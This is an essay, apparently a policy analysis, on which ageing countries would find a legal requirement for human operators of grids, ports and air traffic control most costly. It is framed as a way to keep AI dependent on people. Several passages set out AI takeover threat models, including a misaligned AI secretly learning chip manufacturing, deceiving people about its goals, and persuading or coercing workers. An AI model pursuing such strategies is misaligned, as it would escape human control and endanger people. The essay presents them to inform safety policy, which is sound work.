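# Which countries would find it most costly to keep humans running critical infrastructure

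## Why a state might require human operators

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure quickly harms a whole society, such as power, water, transport and communications. Each has chokepoints that everything downstream depends on, like a grid control room or a large port. People still do much of the work of operating these chokepoints, with a lot of help from machines, and AI systems are becoming able to take over more of it.

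Some writers who worry about an AI takeover want the law to keep AI from running critical infrastructure. A human-operation mandate would do this by requiring people to do the operating work at named chokepoints, even when machines could do it. CleanTechnica's *A Better Way To Look At AI Safety* (2025) contains a blunt version, a ban on AI control of power stations, gas lines and water treatment plants, which inspectors could enforce because they already visit most such sites. Similarly, the journalist Timothy B. Lee told readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, that he would rather keep AI away from the controls of weapons and key infrastructure than try to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI. One reader replied that this was a lot to ask, since it would give up a large part of what AI and robots could add to the economy.

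The burden of requiring human operators would differ from country to country. It might be barely noticeable where workers are plentiful, but a state that is running out of workers might drop the requirement. The first countries to examine are large industrial economies with ageing populations: South Korea, Japan, China, Germany and Italy.

### What AI still needs people for

In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a milestone that makes the safety argument easier to state. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. It would need hardware as well as software, including chips, the industries that make and power them, and robots to build and repair it all.

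Cotra describes what this would take in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Power equipment and buildings wear out, so something has to repair and eventually replace them to keep the chips running. Growth is harder, because once AI systems had improved their code as far as they could, they would need robots to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, put up buildings for the chips and build new power sources to run them. Cotra says no AI system could do this in early 2026. In a follow-up essay, *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), she points out that removing people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output by 100 per cent, since equipment such as tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle.

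A powerful AI system might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals that conflict with what people want. As long as it depends on human labour, killing everyone would shut it down too. The research group AI Impacts published a simple version of this argument. The processors in data centres last about five to seven years. Only a few firms, spread around the world, can carry out each step in making new ones, and their engineers have never written down much of what they know. An AI system might try to learn all of this work before acting against people, but it would have to practise, and people would notice it manufacturing semiconductors or maintaining its own grid more easily than they would notice it deceiving them about its goals.

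Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, reached a compatible view by studying how AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), he lists four things an AI would need: the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to get human help and hide what was going on, and the ability to keep operating without human support. His team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. A human-operation mandate is aimed at the fourth. It might also limit AI's control of physical systems if the law covered chemical plants as well as power stations.

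There is also a slower danger that does not require hostile AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought. Workers can strike, and a government that depends on their taxes has to take some account of their interests. If machines do the work, that pressure fades, even if every machine behaves as its maker intended. On this view, a port's crew matters because everyone else has a use for its cooperation. The paper also expects that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually lose out to those who do not, which weakens the case for a mandate.

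Dependence on people is a weaker restraint on AI systems than it may seem. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and hold it while people still did key physical tasks for them. The systems might persuade some workers and coerce others. AI Impacts replies that these people are numerous and scattered, so winning all of them over would be hard. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay complained that it overstates the obstacles because its author never tried to overcome them from the AI's side.

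Human labour does not always involve human judgement. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a stage of economic growth, before robots replace manual workers, in which AI systems watch those workers through cameras and microphones and advise them in real time. A worker who only follows this advice still does physical work, but it is hard to see how they would restrain anything. To do that, an operator must be able to refuse an instruction and know the job well enough to judge when to refuse.

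### How long the dependence might last

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation for the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee gave very different estimates of when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, and her January essay said it was possible within five. Lee puts the chance within twenty years at under 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

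Robots account for much of the gap. Manufacturers already make humanoid robots by the thousands or tens of thousands, and Cotra believes that these are of little use mainly because their software is not good enough. If so, better software could make many existing robots useful. Lee doubts that the hardware is good enough. No machine matches the fine sense of touch in human hands, and a prototype that breaks down after a few days of use is far less durable than a human body, which can work for decades. Even after someone builds a robot with all the needed abilities, Lee expects it to take another ten to twenty years before there are 100 million or a billion affordable ones. He has seen a similar delay with delivery robots. Six years before the conversation, he saw small robots bringing people lunch on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind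 them has grown a good deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because automating those jobs is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn by trial and error anyway.

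Cotra says that once the number of human workers AI relies on falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover. She guesses that the number is now in the tens of millions, and she would like somebody to track it as it falls. She can imagine a large AI civilisation with only thousands of people left in it. Lee cannot imagine this, arguing that machines may do 95 to 99 per cent of a job but someone has to be at the mine in Chile, or up the telephone pole, to do the rest. A mandate limited to a handful of chokepoints would also cover a fairly small workforce, so a state would need to consider who those people were and who could put pressure on them.

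Events since then have moved many forecasters towards earlier dates, though mostly for mental rather than physical work. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a round of shortened forecasts in November, after METR reported on the pace of research inside the AI company Anthropic. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), from the same month, two forecasters disagree about how soon AI will outdo every human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives better than even odds that it will happen before 2029, while Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about 20 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation, a milestone similar but not identical to Cotra's, is 2040.

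Robotics has made less visible progress. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, wrote in September that physical AI remained mostly in test facilities and demonstration videos. Robots also take time to make (Denain and Rivière, 2026, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*), whereas anyone can copy software. Forethought's rough estimate is that the world's stock of robots could double in about a year once AI controlled them as well as people control their own bodies; the last doubling took six years. How far the news of 2026 favours Cotra therefore depends on whether she is right that the bottleneck is the AI that controls robots. Lee's figure of under 10 per cent within twenty years looks harder to defend than when he gave it, but it would take large numbers of cheap, durable robots to refute it, and those have not arrived.

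Cotra forecasts at least an even chance that AI could do without people by early 2036. If a law meant to preserve AI's dependence on people between 2040 and 2050 first took effect in 2040, it might keep dispatchers at work after that dependence had ended.

An earlier law might do better, because it could delay the milestone itself. Self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense depends both on what AI can do and on what people have allowed it to run. In her example, people keep building and maintaining the power plants, so AI systems that could in principle have learned the work might struggle to keep the grid running without them. Cotra doubts that regulation would hold back adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, since the industry is lightly regulated and quick to automate. Electricity and water companies are more heavily regulated and slower to automate, so her doubt may apply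 less to them. However, she expects AI companies to take over parts of their supply chain where suppliers are slow to automate, and a company with its own power stations would need the public grid's dispatchers less.

If Lee is closer to the truth, a state would have enough time to introduce a mandate, and the main difficulty would be keeping it in place. His numbers imply less than a one in ten chance of self-sufficient AI by about 2046 and a median date in the mid-2070s. A mandate would be worth having throughout the 2040s, but it would have to survive many changes of government while the machines it excluded kept getting cheaper.

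On either forecast, the rule might have to be in place well before AI becomes self-sufficient. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher David Dalrymple, who expected an irrecoverable loss of control in one to five years and human extinction in ten to twenty. If there is a gap like that, a state that waited for capable robots could act too late. Control-room work is also mostly thinking, which Forethought expects machines to take over before physical labour. A mandate for human dispatchers could therefore start to prevent automation years before robots can climb pylons.

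### Operating a grid and watching over one

In the control room of a national grid, for example, dispatchers keep supply equal to demand. They tell power stations to raise or lower their output, route power around failed lines and restore the network after a blackout. Under a human-operation mandate, the dispatchers make these decisions and carry them out. Software may forecast demand or recommend a step, and the automatic devices that cut off a faulty line in a fraction of a second would presumably stay.

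Human oversight is a weaker requirement, which lets an automated system do the operating as long as people can monitor and stop it. For example, software could do all of the dispatchers' work while one person in the room can watch and stop it.

If all the staff walked out, a grid run by human dispatchers would soon get into trouble. An automated grid that people only oversee would keep running, and the public might not notice for some time. Human oversight can catch mistakes, perhaps quite well, but it does not make the AI system dependent on people.

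People may have little choice about keeping the software running, because if they stop it they immediately need another way to run the grid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an organisation running any critical infrastructure can keep the legal authority and the physical means to switch a system off, yet be unable to do so because the consequences would be too severe. Independent backup systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed changeover procedures all reduce the harm from stopping. Dispatchers maintain that expertise by running the grid every day.

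*“Human in the loop” isn’t enough*, an article on the power industry site Energy Central, draws much the same line. It accepts AI that advises human grid operators but strongly objects to an AI agent replacing one. Some proposals fall in between. A speaker in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, would require an AI system to get a person's approval before any consequential action. The person would have to understand the reasons, costs and benefits, and might have to pass a quiz on them. This would give people much more control than a stop button. However, the software would still operate the controls, and the approval would protect people only as long as the software kept requesting it.

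### Why labour shortages might decide who keeps the rule

One country's mandate for human operators does not bind other countries. Another of Lee's readers, who wanted to ban robots with human dexterity, admitted that the ban would have a huge economic cost, that there would be strong incentives to break it, and that it would work only if most of humanity could enforce it against the rest. Requiring human operators in control rooms and ports would raise similar problems. If AI systems can become self-sufficient in any large industrial country that lets them, the requirement's effectiveness depends heavily on whether the country least likely to keep its word complies.

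The case for looking for that country in labour statistics runs as follows.

1. A mandate costs more where workers are scarce, because every person it keeps at a control desk is one whom other employers cannot hire.
2. Four measures show where that will be: how old the population is, how many jobs stand unfilled, how closed the country is to foreign workers, and how many industrial robots its factories use for each person they employ. The thought behind the robot figure is that employers who cannot find people buy machines.
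3. The costlier the rule, the less credible the promise. A commitment is credible when others have reason to expect a state to keep it even after keeping it has become costly.

If all three premises hold, the states that score badly on all four measures could least credibly commit to human operation through 2040–2050. Each premise is open to doubt and is tested against the evidence in the following sections.

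## What a human-operation mandate would cost

A simple formula helps to check whether a shortage of workers really makes a human-operation mandate expensive. It compares a country that keeps people at its chokepoints with one that lets machines take over, and gives the extra cost per year:

*C* = *S*(*w* − *a*) + *uNL*

| Term | Meaning | Does a shortage of workers change it? |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Posts that the law reserves for people, such as one desk in a grid control room | No, the law sets it |
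| *S* | Workers needed to staff those posts | Hardly, since it depends on working hours and leave |
| *w* | Yearly cost of one worker, at the pay that attracts them | Yes, it rises as employers compete |
| *a* | Yearly cost of the automated substitute, per worker replaced | Not directly, but it falls as machines get cheaper |
| *u* | Share of posts left empty, averaged over the year | Yes, if qualified people are among those missing |
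| *L* | Loss to society when one post stays empty for a year | Very little, since it depends on what the post controls |

The first part of the formula, *S*(*w* − *a*), is the extra wage bill. If a machine costs more than a worker, employers would keep the worker anyway, so the mandate adds no cost. The extra wage bill grows as machines get cheaper, up to a maximum of *Sw*, the full cost of the staff, if machines are free. Workers' pay is roughly what they would be worth to another employer, so the wage bill already includes the cost of keeping them from other jobs.

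The rest, *uNL*, is the damage from staffing gaps. Strictly, only damage beyond what an automated system would cause should count, because machines break down too.

### Staffing one post

A post staffed around the clock needs 168 hours of work a week. Someone with a 40-hour week who is away for 52 working days a year for holidays, sickness and training works about 32 hours a week on average. Each post therefore needs 5.25 people (168 ÷ 32).

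*Staffing of Regular, Cyclic 24/7 Operations* (Miller, 2011), a paper for the US pipeline safety regulator, recommends at least five controllers for a single desk. Two desks need at least nine, provided each controller can handle safety problems at the other desk, and three need thirteen. A few large control rooms are therefore cheaper to staff than many small ones.

Miller also advises against leaving one controller alone between two and six in the morning, because a controller who falls ill then may be impossible to replace. Adding a second person to an eight-hour night shift would require another 1.75 workers, bringing the total for a lone post to seven.

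Suppose a mandate requires 250,000 workers, enough to fill about 47,600 posts at 5.25 workers per post. Suppose also that each worker costs €80,000 a year, the machine that could replace them costs €20,000 a year, and the country's annual output is €2 trillion. On these invented figures, the mandate would cost an extra €15 billion a year, or 0.75 per cent of output.

If a labour shortage raised the cost of each worker by 20 per cent, the cost of the mandate would rise to €19 billion. If the machines became free while wages stayed the same, it would rise to €20 billion. Cheaper machines could thus make the mandate as burdensome as a severe labour shortage would, even in countries with plenty of workers.

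### Whether so few workers matter

One objection is that a mandate would employ too few people for ageing to make much difference. If it employed 250,000 people in a labour force of 25 million, they would make up 1 per cent of workers. If the labour force then shrank by a quarter, to 18.75 million, they would make up 1.33 per cent. Repealing the mandate would free at most 250,000 workers, or 4 per cent of the 6.25 million lost, so a government desperate for workers would have better options.

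Some of these occupations are much smaller than that. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, counts 17,584 working air traffic controllers across 38 service providers in its *High-level Summary Report on Preliminary ACE 2024 Data* (2025). The United States has a little over 13,000.

A mandate that also covered construction and repair would need far more people. *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can't be vibe-coded away* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the United States will need about 760,000 additional power and grid workers by 2030. Goldman was making a case for investing in the sector, so the figure may be high. It is still less than half a per cent of the American labour force.

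However, a country with millions of workers can run short of a few thousand specialists. In the 2024 fiscal year, 31 per cent of American air traffic control facilities were more than 10 per cent below their staffing standards, according to the National Academies' *Facility Staffing and Safety* (2025). Most people looking for work cannot fill these jobs without long training. Goldman's estimate of grid workers includes 207,000 who would need three to four years of training.

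Retirements can make the problem worse if many come at once. A control room with 100 dispatchers who each stay for thirty years normally has to replace three or four of them a year. If 40 of them joined during the same four years, they will also retire over about four years, and the control room will need ten new dispatchers a year just to replace that group. It has to start training the replacements well before the vacancies appear. Whether a country faces this problem depends on the ages of its operators, which can differ from those of its workforce as a whole.

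Even qualified operators cannot always replace one another. On 19 July 2025 a signaller at Schöneweide in Berlin fell ill just before a shift, and the railway could not find a replacement. It cancelled 111 suburban trains in full and 301 in part. Deutsche Bahn told the city's parliament that it could not keep general standby staff because each signal box requires its own qualification (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Fachkräftemangel und der Verkehr kommt zum Erliegen?*, 2025).

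The train operator lost nearly €60,000 in payments for that day, not counting the value of the passengers' time. Such failures were rare. Deductions for unstaffed signal boxes came to only €78,905 in all of 2024, and lines run from Berlin's operations centre had no closures of this kind between 2022 and July 2025. People still control the trains from that centre, so a railway can reduce the risk of an unstaffed post by putting its operators in one place, without automating their work.

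### What an empty post can cost

Leaving an operator's post empty can cost much more than the operator's salary if it leads to an outage. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) used a survey of electricity customers to estimate what a one-hour power cut across the Texas grid would cost them. According to Utility Dive, the state regulator adopted its estimate of $35,685 per megawatt-hour.

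Suppose a dispatcher costs $150,000 a year, another invented figure. Staffing one desk around the clock would then cost $787,500 a year. At the Texas value, leaving the desk empty for a year would cost more than staffing it if that led to the loss of 23 megawatt-hours. A cut of 1,000 megawatts would cause that loss in less than a minute and a half, although customers may value such a short interruption differently from a one-hour outage.

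A grid operator short of dispatchers would try hard not to leave a desk empty. It would ask other dispatchers to work overtime or have one person cover two desks. A shortage might therefore tire staff long before it caused a blackout.

American air traffic control shows how hard this damage is to measure. Controllers at understaffed facilities may have to work longer hours, and fatigue is a known cause of errors. Yet in fiscal year 2023, there were 8.59 cases per million operations of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow, 17 per cent below the 2017 to 2019 average. The National Academies could not tell from such trends whether controllers' actions had changed the risk of accidents.

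In 2024, flow-management delays, in which aircraft wait on the ground because the airspace or airport ahead cannot take them, cost European airspace users about €3.9 billion. This was more than the €3.46 billion that EUROCONTROL reports as the cost of employing all air traffic controllers. The delay figure includes delays from bad weather and other causes as well as staff shortages.

The *Performance Review Report* (2025) of EUROCONTROL's Performance Review Commission breaks down by cause the delays that arise en route between airports, which cost €2.8 billion. Controllers' employers attributed 13 per cent of these delays to staffing, 38.8 per cent to air traffic control capacity and 36.2 per cent to weather. If only the staffing delays are counted, missing staff cost about €360 million. Adding all the capacity delays raises this to €1.45 billion. The commission suspects that a lack of controllers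 contributed to some of the delays attributed to capacity and to weather.

If en-route control centres were short of one controller for every twenty they employed, a share assumed here for illustration, the €360 million would equal a loss of about €750,000 per missing controller. That is almost four times the average cost of employing one, which is €197,000. The commission likewise concludes that providing enough capacity in the right places would cost far less than it would save.

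These shortages were concentrated in a few places. Five of Europe's 65 en-route control centres produced 45.5 per cent of the delay while handling 10.6 per cent of controlled flight hours. Budapest alone produced 12.9 per cent of the delay. The war in Ukraine has changed flight routes across the region, and Hungary's spending on controllers rose by 37.4 per cent in 2024. Both *w* and *u* may have been high there, but this is more likely due to a sudden change in traffic than to the age of Hungary's population.

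Shortages of air traffic controllers can also ease fairly quickly. Europe had 12.6 per cent more trainee controllers starting from scratch in 2024 than a year earlier. En-route delay attributed to staffing was 38.8 per cent lower in April 2026 than in April 2025, according to EUROCONTROL's *Network Operations Report April 2026* (2026), though capacity and staffing together still caused about two-thirds of all flow-management delay.

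The small-numbers objection therefore holds for the wage bill but understates the problem of empty posts. Even so, a state can outbid other employers for a small group of workers. In the invented example, paying all 250,000 operators 20 per cent more would cost €4 billion a year, or 0.2 per cent of output. Dispatchers take time to qualify, but a state that starts early enough should be able to fill the posts even while its labour force shrinks. Vacancies in these occupations are likely to be a better guide to *u* than the age of the whole population.

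### Reserving a bottleneck for people

The formula leaves out what happens if human operators hold back the rest of the economy. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) offers a way to think about this by describing a hypothetical economy where AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential to growth. Output can grow without limit only if the amount of this work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and delivering goods. Output can grow without limit even if the amount and value of supplementary work do not. The arts and hospitality may be supplementary.

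For each kind of work, the total amount done is

*X* = *H* + *Q*/*α*

where *H* is the work people do, *Q* is the computing power devoted to the task, and *α* is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. Restrepo proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. To see why, imagine that people keep one bottleneck and machines do everything else. The machines' share of the work keeps expanding while the people's share stays the same. Each addition to the machines' work becomes less useful, and each addition to the people's work becomes more valuable. At some point it pays to move some of the computing power to the task that people had been doing.

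A human-operation mandate prohibits that move. In the equation, this has the same effect as setting *α* to infinity for the reserved work, because no amount of computing power may replace a person.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, works out the infinite case for physical tasks that machines cannot do, and the same algebra applies when the obstacle is a law. Bara assumes that machine work and human work can partly make up for each other (a Cobb–Douglas production function). The growth rate of output is then

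*g*<sub>Y</sub> = (1 − *β*)*g*<sub>Q</sub> + *β*(*g*<sub>H</sub> + *g*<sub>P</sub>)

where *g*<sub>Q</sub> is the growth rate of computing power, *g*<sub>H</sub> that of the human workforce doing the reserved work, and *g*<sub>P</sub> that of its productivity. The share of income that goes to these workers is *β*.

Suppose computing power grows by 10 per cent a year. Without the mandate, output would eventually grow at the same rate. If the reserved work has a *β* of 1 per cent, its workforce shrinks by 1 per cent a year and its productivity stays the same, growth falls to 9.89 per cent. After seven years output is about 0.75 per cent lower than it would have been, a loss as large as the extra wage bill in the earlier example. After twenty years it is about 2 per cent lower.

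The shrinking workforce accounts for only a small part of this loss. If the number of operators stayed constant, growth would be 9.90 per cent instead of 9.89. Nearly all of the loss arises because everything else is growing so fast. A country with a young population that automates quickly could therefore lose more from a mandate than one with an old population that automates slowly, so age may be a poor guide to which country's promise is weakest.

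In Restrepo's model, workers cannot earn more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them. A mandate would remove this ceiling for operators. In Bara's version, operators keep the same share of national income however rich the country becomes, so their wage, *w*, rises with the economy even if workers are plentiful.

The loss could be much larger if machine work cannot make up for a lack of human work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat tasks as links in a chain, where even unlimited amounts of every other task cannot raise output above what the scarcest one allows. One simple case of their model is

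1/*Y* = 1/*X* + 1/*R*

where *Y* is output, *X* is the output that human operators could support and *R* is the output that the rest of the economy could support. Suppose *X* is 100. When *R* is 1, output is 0.99, so the operators reduce it by only 1 per cent. When *R* is 10, they reduce it by 9 per cent, and when *R* is 100, they cut it in half. The same mandate can be almost free for years and then become extremely expensive.

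A country could avoid this by employing more operators as it grew, but then the small-numbers objection would no longer hold. If each operator could support only a fixed amount of output and the economy grew by 7 per cent a year, the number of operators would have to double about every ten years. Starting from 1 per cent of a constant labour force, they would make up all of it after 68 years, or after 18 years if the economy grew by 30 per cent a year.

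The timing of such growth is very uncertain. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, where AI continues past patterns of automation, American growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In another, where the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060. These results are preliminary and date from March 2026, and some forecasters have since come to expect faster AI progress.

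In the slower simulation, people still do many other essential tasks in the 2040s, so replacing grid dispatchers would not speed up growth much. Jones (2026) argues more generally in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. The opportunity cost of a mandate is therefore greatest when the reserved posts are among the few essential jobs that people still do.

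### When a human operator does not slow the plant

Energy production may be a bottleneck even if operating power stations is not. A station with a human operator can generate as much electricity as an automated one if the operator decides quickly enough when to raise output. A larger station does not necessarily need more operators, and better forecasts may allow the same number of dispatchers to run a much larger grid. In that case, *X* in the equation above grows along with *R*, and the mandate costs little more than wages and the damage from any unfilled posts.

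In other jobs, output depends directly on the number of workers. Each air traffic controller can watch only a limited number of aircraft. EUROCONTROL's Performance Review Commission found that delays tended to rise when control centres staffed their sectors of airspace for fewer hours. It also expects European flights to increase by 52 per cent between 2023 and 2050. If each controller still handled the same amount of traffic, Europe would need roughly 9,000 more controllers, which is a small number for a continent but a lot of specialists to train. A port that required a person to drive every crane would face a similar limit if automated cranes could work faster.

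In the invented example, the extra wage bill was 0.75 per cent of output, so the opportunity cost would exceed it once using people reduced output by more than 0.75 per cent. Grid control rooms might never reach that point at ordinary rates of growth. Ports and airspace could reach it sooner, especially if automation elsewhere greatly increased the volume of goods and flights.

Replacing the mandate with human oversight might not remove this cost entirely. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real limit on growth is the cost of having people verify what machines do. Overseers who had to understand and check every important decision could also slow the system down. A person who only watched a screen and could press a stop button would cost less.

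The law's wording could matter a great deal if the number of power stations grew very quickly. Requiring a separate crew at every station would mean doubling the number of operators each time the number of stations doubled. Letting one crew run many stations from a shared control room would take far fewer operators, but each crew would then control more of the country's power supply.

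## Ageing and the shrinking workforce

A population's ages are easier to project than its vacancies, immigration rules or robot purchases. Everyone who will be 20 or older in 2040 is already alive, so the number of people aged 20 to 64 in that year depends only on deaths and migration. Births after 2034 will not affect the same number for 2054.

The old-age ratio is the number of people aged 65 and over per 100 people aged 20 to 64:

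old-age ratio = 100 × (people aged 65 and over) ÷ (people aged 20 to 64)

The figures below come from the OECD's *Demographic old-age to working-age ratio*, which uses the medium projection in the UN's World Population Prospects 2024. The UN should publish its next edition in July 2027, according to Our World in Data's *Old-age dependency ratio* (2024).

| Country | 2024 | 2054 | Rise, 2024–2054 | 2084 |
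|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 29.3 | 84.5 | 55.2 | 122.0 |
| Japan | 54.9 | 80.0 | 25.1 | 81.6 |
| Italy | 42.0 | 76.6 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| Spain | 34.9 | 76.2 | 41.3 | 76.8 |
| China | 23.1 | 64.2 | 41.1 | 115.9 |
| Germany | 39.8 | 59.7 | 19.9 | 58.8 |
| United States | 30.8 | 42.9 | 12.1 | 52.7 |

Korea now has 3.4 people aged 20 to 64 for each person aged 65 or over. In 2054 it would have 1.2.

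The OECD's table has no figures for the 2040s. A straight line between 2024 and 2054 puts the old-age to working-age ratio in 2040 at about 68 in Japan and 59 in Korea, with Korea overtaking Japan in 2049. The Asian edition of the OECD's *Demographic old-age to working-age ratio* also gives 2049 as the year Korea becomes the oldest OECD country, so Japan should remain older than Korea for most of the decade. The same method would probably underestimate the ratio for Europe, because the European Commission's *Demographic transformation in the EU* (2026) projects that most of the EU's ageing will happen by about 2045.

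South Korea's statisticians projected in 2022 that people aged 65 and over would make up 35.3 per cent of the country's nationals in 2040, according to The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea in 20 Years* (2022). Including foreign residents would lower the share to about 34 per cent. Italy's latest official projection, Istat's *Previsioni della popolazione residente, delle famiglie e delle forze lavoro* (2026), shows the country reaching a similar share, 34.5 per cent, in 2050.

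### Counting from 15 or from 20

Many publications count working age from 15 instead of 20, which lowers the ratio by adding teenagers to the denominator. Italy's ratio for 2024 is 42.0 in the OECD's table but 38.4 in Eurostat's *Population structure and ageing*, which starts at 15. Starting at 20 suits the question better because most people aged 15 to 19 in these countries are still in education, and hardly any could run a control room.

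*The Growing Burden of Old-Age Dependency* (Fleck, 2026) gives UN figures for 2050, using the wider age range, of 75.6 for Korea and 70.4 for Italy. A Korean version of the same article from the data company Statista (2026) adds 52.3 for China and 37.9 for the United States. The four countries rank in the same order as in the OECD's figures for 2054.

Mixing the two kinds of figure can change the order, however. In the OECD's table, which uses the same year and age range for both countries, China is at 64.2 and Germany at 59.7, so China is older by 4.5 points. Comparing China's 52.3 with Germany's 59.7 would make China look younger. China's two figures differ partly because one uses a wider age range and partly because China ages quickly between 2050 and 2054.

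### Level or rise

Korea has the highest ratio in 2054 and the largest rise. Japan has the second-highest ratio, but its rise of 25 points is only the fifth largest. China has the fifth-highest ratio but the third-largest rise. Germany and the United States rank lowest on both measures.

The rise seems the better guide for a mandate adopted now, because a government starts with its existing workforce, wages and retirement rules. If it can staff its control rooms today, it needs to know how much harder staffing them will become.

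Japan has already been through much of its ageing. Its ratio rose by 32 points between 1994 and 2024, the largest thirty-year rise so far in the OECD's table. Japan's population aged 15 to 64 fell by 11 per cent between 2007 and 2022, from 83 million to 74 million. Yet the OECD reports that the labour force grew by 3 per cent, because more women and older people went to work. Italy faces a rise about as large as Japan's past one. Spain, China and especially Korea face larger rises, and no country in the table has yet coped with anything comparable.

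The level still matters, because a country can make some of these adjustments only once. About 79 per cent of people aged 55 to 64 have jobs in Japan, compared with 75 per cent in Germany and around 60 per cent in Italy, according to Fleck. Italy therefore has more room than Japan to increase employment in this age group.

Forecasts of Japan's workforce vary widely depending on how many more people they assume will work. La Voce di New York (2024) reported a Japanese government institute's forecast that the country would have 57.7 million workers in 2040, almost 10 million fewer than in 2022. With steady economic growth and many more women and older people in work, the figure would be 67.3 million, slightly more than in 2022. The institute's previous forecast, which assumed no growth, was 52.5 million. Official scenarios also rely on immigration. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare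 expects the foreign labour force to grow from 1.8 million in 2020 to between 4.1 and 4.5 million in 2040.

Even a growing workforce can leave employers short of labour if people work fewer hours. Jiji Press' *Japan Labor Shortage Seen Expanding to 3.84 M. Workers in 2035* reports an estimate by Persol Research and Consulting and Chuo University that Japan will gain almost 4 million workers between 2023 and 2035. The labour shortage would still grow by 85 per cent, to the equivalent of 3.84 million workers, because each person would work less. In a control room, a post staffed around the clock would need 5.6 operators instead of 5.25 if the average operator worked 30 hours a week instead of 32.

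The Recruit Works Institute forecasts a much larger shortage, of 11 million workers by 2040, even without significant economic growth. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare counts about 3.2 million jobless people who are looking for work and another 4.6 million who would like a job but are not looking, most commonly because of illness, injury or old age. Employing all of them would still leave a gap of more than 3 million. Japan's remaining 25-point rise could therefore be harder to absorb than an equal rise in a country with more unused labour.

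In the thirty years after 2054, the ratio hardly changes in Japan, Spain and Germany, but it climbs to 122 in Korea and 116 in China. If self-sufficient AI arrives as late as Lee expects, a Korean or Chinese mandate would keep getting harder to sustain for decades after 2050.

### How migration changes the figures

Immigrants to Europe tend to be younger than the people already there, so a projection that assumes more immigration usually has a lower old-age ratio. Suppose a country has 60 people aged 65 and over for every 100 of working age. If immigration adds ten people of working age for every 100 already there, the ratio falls to about 55. But the newcomers will also grow old, so a country that wanted to keep the ratio down would need more immigrants later.

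The OECD compared the UN's projections with those that Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, published in 2023. Eurostat's ratios for 2050 were 10 points lower for Italy and Spain and 8 points lower for Germany. Subtracting the same amounts from the UN's figures for 2054 gives about 67 for Italy, 66 for Spain and 52 for Germany. Italy's ratio would then rise by 25 points between 2024 and 2054, as much as Japan's, and Germany's would rise by 12, as much as that of the United States.

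Ranking countries this way would be unfair, because the figures for Japan and the United States would still use the UN's assumptions. But the exercise shows how much a European country's position depends on whose projection is used. For migration to explain all of Italy's 10-point gap, Eurostat would have to assume about 15 per cent more working-age people in Italy than the UN does.

Istat's newer projection for Italy has 34.5 per cent of residents aged 65 or over in 2050 and 55.3 per cent aged 15 to 64. That implies 62.4 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 15 to 64, compared with 70.4 in the UN's projection for the same year. Istat assumes that yearly net immigration will fall from about 296,000 in 2025 to 204,000 in 2050. It considers further ageing almost certain but is less sure of the size of the working-age population, mainly because migration is hard to predict.

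Eurostat has revised its projections for Italy and Spain since 2023. Its *Population projections in the EU* (2023) put Italy's population in 2100 at 50.2 million and Spain's at 45.1 million. In the round released in April 2026, Italy's population falls by 24 per cent from its 2025 level, to about 45 million, while Spain's grows slightly, to nearly 50 million. The demographers interviewed in *EU population to fall by 12% by 2100* (Yanatma, 2026) name migration as the main reason European countries' prospects differ so much. The totals for 2100 do not show how much the ratios for 2050 have changed, but the gap between Eurostat's and the UN's projections for Spain may now be quite different.

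The new projections also assume that a shortage of workers attracts immigrants. Whenever the population aged 15 to 64 shrinks, Eurostat (2026) adds immigration from outside the EU equal to 10 per cent of that year's decline. One alternative scenario raises this to 25 per cent. The projected old-age ratio therefore depends on an assumption about immigration policy, and a country that refused to admit these people would age faster than Eurostat projects.

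Without net migration, the EU would lose an average of 2.4 million people aged 15 to 64 each year between 2025 and 2050, according to the European Commission. With the migration Eurostat assumes, it would still lose 1.2 million a year.

Korea's figures also depend on the UN's expectation that the country's fertility rate will recover from its low of about 0.7 children per woman (Our World in Data, 2026). This assumption matters little for the 2040s, since a child born in 2030 will be only 20 in 2050. But if fertility never recovers, Korea's ratio in 2084 could be higher than the projected 122.

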